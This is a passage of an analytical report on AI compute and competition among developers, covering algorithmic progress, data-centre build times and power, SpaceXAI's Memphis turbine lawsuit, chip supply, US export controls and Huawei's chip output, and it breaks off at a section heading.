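The missing progress turned out to depend largely on scale. Most of it came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's gain was 7.9 at an easy target for loss and 29 at a harder one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, it was 352. A second change concerned how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. Developers had been making their models too big for the amount of data, and correcting this was worth another 3.7 at 2023 scale. Everything else was worth 2.6:

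352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. With only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be about 20-fold. A small developer that adopted all these methods would have benefited much less than a large one, so better methods may even widen the gap between small and large developers instead of closing it.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the experiments used models thousands of times smaller than those at the frontier, and a small error in the LSTM's scaling curve would change the result a lot. The study also stops in 2023 and does not test changes in data. Patel and Han (2026) tested these in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained models with combinations of public model recipes and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared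 the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains appeared at small scale and came from public data, so they could help developers with little compute keep up, but they would help large developers too.

### How much compute a discovery takes

Many important methods began as experiments that used little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind each one from its original publication. Half could have been developed with at most eight H100 chips. The team that invented the Transformer trained its models on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they were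 faster ways to do the same arithmetic, although some required many chips for a short test.

Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year. If these trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Even that is less than 0.2% of what SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers by compute, had at the end of 2025.

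These numbers suggest that a shortage of compute shouldn't stop a well-funded developer from inventing things. But Barnett counted only what researchers reported in their successful papers, which leaves out failed attempts, later checks at larger scale and anything a company kept secret. OpenAI's 2024 budget gives a very different impression. By Epoch AI's breakdown, the company spent more than nine dollars on experiments and other development work for every dollar on final training runs.

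Searching for a discovery can take much more compute than the discovery itself. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a method that depends on scale may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment, so researchers learn its value only by trying it on a large model. A developer that can run only small experiments would tend to discard the methods that matter most at the frontier.

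But OpenAI's spending doesn't prove that it needed all those experiments, because companies with plenty of chips have little reason to use them carefully. Barnett expects researchers short of compute to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. A developer can also avoid much of the search for methods by copying what others have published or revealed through their products. A company that wants to be first with a method therefore needs research compute much more than one that is content to adopt it a few months later.

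### When a gap in compute becomes a lasting gap in capability

Whether a developer whose compute grows more slowly falls further behind depends partly on how one measures capability. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) work out the condition mathematically in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Suppose that a leader and a smaller rival start with the same effective compute, C₀. Hardware and methods improve for both, but the leader also increases its spending each year. After t years the leader has bᵗC₀ and the rival has aᵗC₀, where b > a > 1, so the ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's grows without limit.

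If the measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap still closes eventually, because both developers approach the same limit. In chess, for example, the strongest programs run on far more computing power than a phone has, but a cheap phone can now beat the world champion. The extra power makes no difference if performance is measured by wins against humans.

In the equation from the study of 809 models, the benchmark gap between a leader and a rival that always has a tenth of the leader's compute also nearly disappears as their scores approach 100%. The leader scores 69% when the rival scores 50%, 95% when the rival scores about 90%, and 99% when the rival scores almost 98%.

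If the measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. An example is performance that grows like log log log C. Taking the logarithm of each developer's compute once gives roughly t log b and t log a, which keep moving apart. Taking it again gives log t + log log b and log t + log log a, which differ by a constant. The gap therefore stays fixed if performance grows like log log C, and it persists or widens if performance grows faster.

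The task time horizon grows much faster than that. If a task has many steps, each with a small chance of error ε, and one error ruins the result, a model can complete about 0.69/ε steps with a 50% chance of success. That is about 69 steps for a model with a 1% error rate and about 690 for one with a 0.1% error rate. The two models would look almost equal on a test of single steps, scoring 99% and 99.9%, but a customer could hand the second model projects ten times as long with the same chance of success.

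Convergence may take a long time, and the gap normally widens before it narrows. Fogelson and colleagues assume that methods eventually spread to everyone. Where the best model wins all the business, a narrower gap doesn't help developers who are behind much, because a very small lead is enough to win it.

For indices that combine many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's, the gap should persist. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that the underlying capability scale rises in line with the logarithm of compute. This makes it possible to turn a gap in compute into a rough lag in time:

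lag in years = log(leader's compute / rival's compute) / log(b)

OpenAI's compute has quadrupled each year, and Barnett cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. Together, these make effective compute grow about twelvefold a year (b = 12). At that rate, a rival with half the leader's compute and the same growth would stay 3.3 months behind. If the two started level but the rival's compute only doubled each year while the leader's quadrupled, the rival would fall 3.3 months further behind every year. Within two years it would be more than six months behind and no longer frontier-competitive.

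This supports the argument's emphasis on growth. A developer with somewhat less compute falls a few months behind, but one whose compute grows more slowly for several years loses its place at the frontier. The formula is less good at predicting the leaders' order. Based on the compute each company had at the end of 2025, it would put Anthropic about two months behind OpenAI and SpaceXAI about five. By August 2026, Anthropic's best model was level with OpenAI's or slightly ahead, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 had been about seven months behind when it was released. Differences in methods, staff and release dates can evidently move a developer several months ahead or behind, as much as the differences in compute between these companies.

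A developer's standing also affects how much compute it can get. A developer with a successful model earns more and attracts more investors, so it can rent more chips. This explains some of the correlation between compute and standing.

### The acceleration of 2026 and AI-driven research

METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before. If AI systems caused this by finding better training methods, compute might soon matter less than the quality of a developer's automated researchers. But the evidence for that is thin. Cotra, Denain and their co-author fitted two straight lines to results from a small set of models and placed the change in slope in February 2026. Unusually slow progress before then would produce the same change in slope as unusually fast progress afterwards.

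The earlier period was probably slow. In *gw's Shortform*, the online commentator gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then scaled up quickly with compute it already had. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation.

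If gw is right, the episode is evidence against the view that capacity alone is enough. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its pretraining loss hardly improved. Reasoning models kept it at the frontier in those years. But once it had solved the pretraining problem, its large stock of chips let it benefit within months, which a developer with the same ideas and few chips could not have done.

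Loss is falling faster, but capability indices have not yet sped up to match. In December, METR offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For now, loss data alone are a poor basis for predicting how developers' rankings will change.

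Better evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Productivity rose less than code output because code is only part of research. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for chips to run it.

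AI-driven research could weaken the link between compute and staying at the frontier by making training more efficient. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the current acceleration. A developer that found such gains first could beat a rival with more compute, at least until the methods spread.

Some researchers expect a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software and each improvement speeds up the next, without additional hardware. How far this can go depends on the kind of method that the AI systems find. Methods that work best at large scale are an obstacle, because part of their benefit arrives only as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such methods make an explosion less likely, but thinks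 the effect is small. Davidson's reasoning is that companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows only modestly in that time, so little of the measured progress can be due to bigger training runs. Davidson is guessing about how companies measure progress, and wants them to publish the data that would settle it.

A company with human researchers needs compute for their experiments. If AI agents do the research, it also needs compute to run the agents, so a larger fleet of chips provides both more researchers and more experiments. Most likely, the size of a single training run will become a weaker indicator of a model's capability, while the size of a developer's whole fleet will matter more.

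### Necessary and sufficient: Amazon and Microsoft

A developer seems to need a large fleet of chips to lead the field. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set all 13 new records on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and early August 2026, and by Epoch AI's median estimates, the same three had the most compute at the end of 2025. Staying within a few months of the leaders may take much less compute, since Chinese developers such as Moonshot have done it with fewer resources.

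Owning a lot of compute is not enough to keep a developer at the frontier. Amazon and Microsoft are among the five companies that together own 71% of the world's AI compute, but neither was among the five highest-scoring developers on Epoch AI's index in August 2026. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo came out on 1 December, too late for that ranking.

Microsoft's case shows that efficiency isn't sufficient either. The company had chips and efficient methods, but it made none of the frontier-setting models in the study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues. They estimated that a small developer would need 60.5 times as much training compute to get the same results as Microsoft. Among the major developers, only Nvidia was more efficient, and only slightly. Both results may partly reflect a focus on small models, where there is weak evidence that high efficiency is easier to achieve.

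Amazon and Microsoft use much of their hardware to serve other developers, including Anthropic in Amazon's case and OpenAI in Microsoft's. Their experience is therefore evidence about owning chips, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a company gives a huge fleet to its own AI laboratory. Meta did that and still fell behind, so its experience is stronger evidence against the view that compute is enough.

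## How fast data centres are built, and what sets the pace

A developer with the money and chips for its next expansion can still fall behind if the building or the electricity is late. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 large US sites and estimated the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power at 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI now estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of that, so the land, buildings and utility works that usually delay a project are less than a third of its cost.

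### From empty land to a training run

Developers choose land mainly for its access to power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that distance from users matters little, because a model takes far longer to process a request than the data takes to travel. Some of the largest US projects are therefore in the Midwest and the South, where natural gas is easier to get and regulation is lighter. A builder typically needs permits for construction, water and air quality. Even a site on grid power normally needs an air permit, because its backup diesel generators pollute. Rules vary so much by location that a typical time for getting permits would not be useful.

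Local opposition can add delay. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71% of US adults opposed AI data centres in their area. Pew found that the share who consider data centres mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which cites both surveys, lists eight projects that residents or courts have contested, blocked or cancelled, alongside 96 large sites that are running or under construction. The list of eight was compiled by hand and probably misses projects that developers dropped early. New York's governor ordered a moratorium on very large data centres in July 2026, and the state is still deciding whether it covers a 500 MW project that a Native American tribe and the Sierra Club are fighting in court, according to a Guardian story in AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*.

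The wait for electricity is usually the longest step. The property firm JLL puts the average US wait at four years, while the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, according to *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). A builder that applied for power on the day construction began would, on average, wait another two years or more after finishing the shell. A November report by the International Energy Agency identifies power grids, not chips, as the bottleneck, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). Equipment is part of the problem, as waits for large transformers, switchgear and batteries have grown to as long as five years, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Particle.news' *AI Data Center Buildout Hits Grid Bottlenecks, Forcing Delays and Off-Grid Plans*.

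Builders can avoid the grid queue by generating their own electricity. The energy-data firm Cleanview expects 30% of planned capacity to run on dedicated power, and Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas generation for data centres. Nearly all such sites connect to the grid eventually, so generating their own power mostly lets them open sooner. Gas turbines need their own air permits, and large orders arrive in stages. In 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, had reserved 1,140 MW of turbines from one supplier, which did not expect all of them to be running until the second quarter of 2027, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*.

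Construction has become faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used weekly satellite images to follow 138 US projects due in 2025, and found that the median build took five months less than older planning models assumed. Large campuses went up as quickly as small ones, partly because builders reuse standard modules. Meta's 11 projects were slower than average overall, but at one site the first structures appeared eight weeks after land clearing began. Meta put chips in climate-controlled tents there while the permanent buildings were still going up. The supply of skilled workers is also a constraint, according to industry research summarised by Vincent (2026) in *Reports*.

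Epoch AI assumes that, once the roof is on, it takes 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect the network, or longer if the cooling or power equipment is late. Chip deliveries have their own delays, but these can overlap with construction. Training can start before the campus is complete, because large sites open one building or hall at a time. Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's first Memphis site, had the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s running on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 three weeks later.

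### Announced, energised and usable capacity

Much of the data-centre capacity that companies announce for a given year doesn't open in that year. In March 2026 Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm, counted at least 16 GW due to open during the year, of which only about 5 GW was under construction. Building usually takes 12 to 18 months, so at normal speed none of the other 11 GW could open in time. A quarter of the projects hadn't disclosed how they would get power, according to Latitude Media (2026). SynMax found that nearly 600 projects with over 30 GW had claimed a 2026 opening, and considered about 10 GW likely. Sightline and SynMax both sell this kind of tracking and benefit if customers distrust announcements. Their totals differ widely, but in both counts only about a third of the announced capacity was on course.

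Planned expansions can also pass from one company to another. Oracle and OpenAI dropped plans to expand their flagship site at Abilene, Texas, according to a Bloomberg report listed by Nowak (2026). Epoch AI now lists an expansion there with Microsoft as owner and user.

A site is energised when it can draw power for its computing equipment. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, others when the first cluster of chips is online. Usable capacity is smaller than energised capacity, because a large training run needs the chips, network and cooling to keep working together. In the early months of SpaceXAI's data centres, frequent power failures forced researchers to pause projects for hours and lose some training progress, according to 杨's *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information.

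### Timelines of five sites

Epoch AI estimates each site's capacity over time from satellite images, permits and company statements. The table gives H100 equivalents, except in the last column.

| Site and owner | First chips running | Capacity at that date | Capacity by end of May 2026 | IT power, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | August 2024 | 25,000 | 280,000 | below 824 MW |
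| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | June 2025 | 300,000 | 690,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | September 2025 | 130,000 | 510,000 | 824 MW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | October 2025 | 92,000 | 760,000 | below 824 MW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | October 2025 | 280,000 | 560,000 | 946 MW |

xAI's Colossus 1 is the best-known example of fast construction. xAI says it was told to expect 24 months, and it installed the first 100,000 chips in 122 days. It was this fast partly because it used a former Electrolux factory, as the investment firm BOND notes, so it didn't have to construct a building. For Colossus 2, xAI bought a warehouse on 7 March 2025 and within six months had installed enough cooling for about 200 MW.

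Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, was growing corn and soybeans in early 2024, and by late 2025 seven buildings there were drawing about 525 MW, according to neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. It therefore took longer to build from the start than Colossus 1, but it was larger when its first chips came online. Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, opened at about the same time as Colossus 2 and had overtaken it by May. SpaceXAI's first build was exceptionally fast, but by the time of its second, rivals were adding capacity just as quickly.

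Even these fast projects seem to have missed their expected dates. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that New Carlisle would reach 1 GW of total power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Its later estimates make a rough check possible. A gigawatt of total power leaves about 833 MW for computing at an Amazon site and 714 MW at a SpaceXAI site, after cooling and other overheads. At the chip efficiencies given earlier:

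New Carlisle: 833 MW × 750 H100e per MW ≈ 625,000 H100e

Colossus 2: 714 MW × 1,210 H100e per MW ≈ 864,000 H100e

New Carlisle passed that level between February and late March. Colossus 2 was still at 560,000 in early April, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.1 million in July. Abilene was at 510,000 in late May, and its next large increase was due in November. So each site was probably one to five months late, though Epoch AI's dates can be off by three months. Even so, Colossus 2 took only about 13 to 16 months to reach a gigawatt, close to the shortest time in Epoch AI's original range.

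### The largest sites, and what a delay costs

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, puts New Carlisle first with about 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. Four in five of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order is uncertain. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin ranks first by planned size, with 2,263 MW due in 2028, and New Carlisle ranks second with 1,925 MW.

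Colossus 2 is the largest by computing capacity because its chips are more efficient. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put it at about 1.48 million H100e on 27 November. If its chips are mostly GB200s, that capacity would require about 1.2 GW, so it may now lead in power as well.

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Suppose a developer plans a site that would match the record on its opening day, and the site opens late. Its size relative to the new record holder is then:

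share of the record = 2^(−months late / 7)

A data centre that would have matched the record for computing capacity if built on time reaches 74% of the record if it opens three months late, 55% if six months late and 30% if a year late. These figures assume a growth trend based on only ten observations. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors, growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, which would put the share after a six-month delay between 66% and 44%. Epoch AI also finds that the record for power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, which would make the six-month share 66%. The difference comes from newer chips, which a late site can also install, so some of the loss applies only if the developer has already bought its chips.

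In practice the record for the largest site rises in jumps. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so a delay in early 2027 may not set a developer back much. Three much larger sites are then due within about three months, ending with Meta's Hyperion, which is due in January 2028 with about 3.7 million H100e. A site as large as Colossus 2 is now would be close to the record if it opened in September 2027, but would have about 40% of Hyperion's capacity if it opened six months later.

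The financial loss from a delay is easier to estimate. In *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, Gaffney cites Cleanview's calculation that AI data centres can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, delaying a gigawatt by six months costs $5–6 billion in revenue. The Decoder reported that SpaceX's stock-market filing included plans to spend $2.8 billion on gas turbines over three years. If the turbines bring a gigawatt online four months sooner, the added revenue would exceed that spending, not counting fuel and legal risk.

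### The price of speed in Memphis

SpaceXAI took on a good deal of that legal risk. xAI bought a former power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to avoid local resistance to turbines in Memphis, and powered Colossus 2 from there. Mississippi's regulators had decided that portable turbines could run for up to a year without air permits. By July 2026 the regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines at the site, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged, with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW.

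In April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued under the Clean Air Act, alleging that SpaceXAI was running an unpermitted power plant. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. Gaffney describes a constant drone that keeps nearby children awake.

The US Justice Department asked the court in June to dismiss the suit, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. The judge refused, according to the NAACP's lawyers in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). On 30 October the same court rejected SpaceXAI's motion to dismiss, holding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, according to CNBC reporting in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses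 Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't decide whether the company broke the law.

Losing the case could disrupt Colossus 2, which probably gets much of its electricity from the turbines. By Epoch AI's figures, the site needed up to about 1.3 GW in early November, including overheads, which is less than the turbines can supply. SpaceX's filing lists injunctions and revoked permits as risks to its AI business. Even so, SpaceXAI has already gained many months of computing by not waiting for the grid. A company that expects to win such a case, or to have a grid connection by the time it loses, has a strong incentive to build without waiting.

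The construction methods also caused problems. At Colossus 1, xAI had thousands of contractors laying cooling pipes, power lines and network cables in the same areas at the same time. It opened its first two sites with much less backup equipment than large cloud companies use, and some facilities ran for months without backup cooling or power, so a single failure could stop a whole cluster. Staff had wide freedom to buy equipment, which left the sites with parts that didn't match. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceXAI also had trouble using Colossus 1 for Grok because of slow connections and mismatched chips.

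On 3 September, construction work accidentally disrupted a power line in Memphis and caused an outage. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Claude and ChatGPT also failed that morning, but Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of a common cause. OpenAI attributed the first of its two disruptions to a routing error.

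By then, Elon Musk had replaced the people in charge. In late June, Wesley Salandro, who had run production of SpaceX's Falcon and Dragon rockets, took over the data-centre team from Dan Rowland. The heads of physical infrastructure, data-centre security, purchasing and finance left in the following weeks, and SpaceX brought in more than 300 rocket and satellite engineers for rotations of six to eight weeks. The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out* linked the changes to "civil engineering concerns".

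The new managers want more backup power and cooling, more thorough testing before a site opens and less temporary equipment. They have also given staff less freedom to buy parts and make decisions on site. These changes take time, and The Information's unnamed sources expect expansion to slow. SpaceXAI had already postponed sites outside Memphis several times, including in Texas, according to IT之家's *消息称SpaceX数据中心出现工程、稳定性问题，马斯克调整建设团队* (2026). The growth of Colossus 2 in the autumn suggests that work at the existing sites hasn't stalled. A better test of the new approach is whether SpaceX reaches its target of more than 2 GW by the end of the year, up from 1.4 GW in June.

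### Whether building first gives a lasting lead

SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 was the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's data from September 2024 to June 2025. The largest site then changed six times in less than a year, among sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and none stayed the largest for as long as four months. Yet neither SpaceXAI nor Meta set any of the capability records described earlier. OpenAI set most of them, but it used the largest site for only about ten weeks, when that was Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta.

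Google's capacity is the most spread out. Epoch AI's incomplete data include 13 Google sites operating in mid-May 2026. Together they had about 1.6 million H100e, but the largest had about 310,000, less than half as much as New Carlisle. Google set some of the capability records without having the largest data centre.

Anthropic's case better supports the view that the largest site matters. New Carlisle was the largest site for about eight of the eleven months after June 2025, and Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025. But New Carlisle accounted for only about 40% of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of that year. The speed-up could have come from having so many chips in one place, from growth in Anthropic's total compute or from better methods, and Epoch AI's data can't separate these causes.

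Having several sites also limits the damage from a delay at any one of them. By the earlier formula for turning a compute gap into a lag, a developer that lacks a site meant to provide a fifth of its capacity falls about one month behind its plan, or 3.3 months if the site was meant to provide half. SpaceXAI has nearly all its chips at two sites near Memphis, so it is much more exposed to a single court order or damaged power line than OpenAI or Google. Anthropic now uses sites belonging to several companies, including SpaceXAI.

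Site size would matter more if the largest training runs outgrew most data centres. Developers can spread experiments, customer traffic and much of reinforcement learning across several sites, but pretraining requires chips to exchange results constantly. According to Epoch AI, companies have linked separate campuses for a single run, but only below frontier scale. In November 2025 it estimated that the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100e within two years if trends held, well above what Colossus 2 has now. If developers haven't learned to train across campuses by then, the few companies with access to the sites due in late 2027 and early 2028 could have an advantage that earlier record holders did not have.

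## Access to chips, export controls and the Chinese developers

Developers need chips as well as data centres, and most can get them if they pay enough and wait. Chinese developers can't legally import the best chips, yet several stay within months of the frontier. Their progress is hard to reconcile with the view that compute determines who keeps up.

### Where chip supply is tight

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips, but other companies manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds a model's parameters and feeds them to the logic dies. Advanced packaging joins the parts on an interposer, a base with thousands of tiny wires. A logic die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine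 two of them with eight stacks of HBM, as Epoch AI explains in its comparison of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

A shortage at any of these stages limits the number of finished chips. All three are now tight, according to S&P Global research cited in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and memory makers are moving production from consumer electronics to AI. Supply is still growing quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is more than all chipmakers combined had sold for AI by the end of 2025.

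Most of these chips go to the companies that can place the largest orders. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected their spending to rise by 75% in 2026. Projects backed by governments outside the US accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Smaller developers mostly rent chips. US government rules also put American customers ahead of Chinese ones.

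### Chips other than Nvidia's

A developer can avoid waiting for Nvidia's chips and paying its profit margin by using Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or AMD's chips. The 44% difference in hourly cost between a TPUv7 and a GB200 suggests that the saving can be large. Google's chips also work well in large groups. Google can link 9,216 TPUv7s directly, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. But the shortage affects these alternatives too, because their designers also depend on TSMC and the same few memory makers.

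A developer that gives up Nvidia chips mainly loses CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which most AI researchers write programs for and which has had many years of testing. To move a model to another kind of chip, engineers have to rewrite and tune the small programs that carry out each arithmetic step, then check that the model's answers are as good as before. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips also tie a developer to one company, whereas many cloud companies rent out Nvidia chips.

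Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made Claude's answers worse. According to Anthropic, one was a wrong setting on servers using Google's TPU chips, which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another was an error in the TPU compiler that made the model pick from the wrong tokens. The faults took longer to find because the symptoms differed between types of chip. Supporting a second kind of chip takes much the same engineering work for ten thousand chips as for a million, so it is much more worthwhile for a developer with a large fleet.

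### US export controls in December 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which AI chips may go to China. It measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed but more memory.

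These are the main rules:

- **Sales to China.** Officials consider each licence application individually if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips are too powerful, and officials normally refuse a licence for those. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also limits shipments of a product to China to half the number that US customers have received. The seller must show that the exports won't delay US orders or take manufacturing capacity from US customers.
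- **Chinese companies abroad.** Officials normally refuse licences for advanced chips going to a Chinese company's operations in other countries.
- **Remote access.** Sellers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide Chinese companies with a total TPP above 12 million. That is only about 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres.
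- **Diversion.** Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying US-owned customers.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the last two rules, which date from 19 November 2026. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for such companies to train advanced models on US chips.

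US policy changed direction several times before that:

- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also covered the parameters of some closed models.
- **May 2025:** The Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule. Nvidia sold none of its H20 chips in China in the quarter to July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.
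- **December 2025:** President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy H200s, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.
- **January 2026:** The case-by-case policy took effect. In the same week the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control cloud rental. Wise, in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, notes that the department did not then count renting out chips as an export. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).
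- **August 2026:** ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s under the new policy. Each could have up to about 100,000, but most had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
- **November 2026:** Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200-class chips to China, without explaining why. Two days later the remote-access rule took effect and formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

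The rules changed too often for a developer in China to plan a two-year expansion around them. Beijing has added to the uncertainty by restricting H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on US technology.

### How much Huawei can make

Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei could compensate with larger dies, but those are more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share of good dies is:

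yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. With one defect per 500 square millimetres, 26% of dies measuring 665 square millimetres would work, compared with 45% of dies measuring 400. The larger size is roughly that of the dies in Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, and the smaller is roughly that of the dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for this reason. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* pointed out that, oddly, Huawei planned to make its 2026 chip less powerful than the one before it, and the smaller dies would also explain that.

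Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. But the version with high-bandwidth memory offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, if it costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model can generate text, so Huawei's chips are better suited to generating text than to training.

Memory also limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates its output in 2026 from the memory available for each type of chip:

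| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output and about half of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. A third of the chips need foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that memory this year.

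Chinese memory production is growing, but Nvidia is also getting more compute out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028 and nine times as much compute per gigabyte:

Huawei's output / Nvidia's output ≈ 1 / (11 × 9) ≈ 1%

This calculation assumes that Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. If it also smuggled in ten times as much as China produced, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. So the forecast depends little on how well the US stops memory smuggling, and more on whether Chinese factories and Nvidia meet their targets.

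### The Horinger data centre

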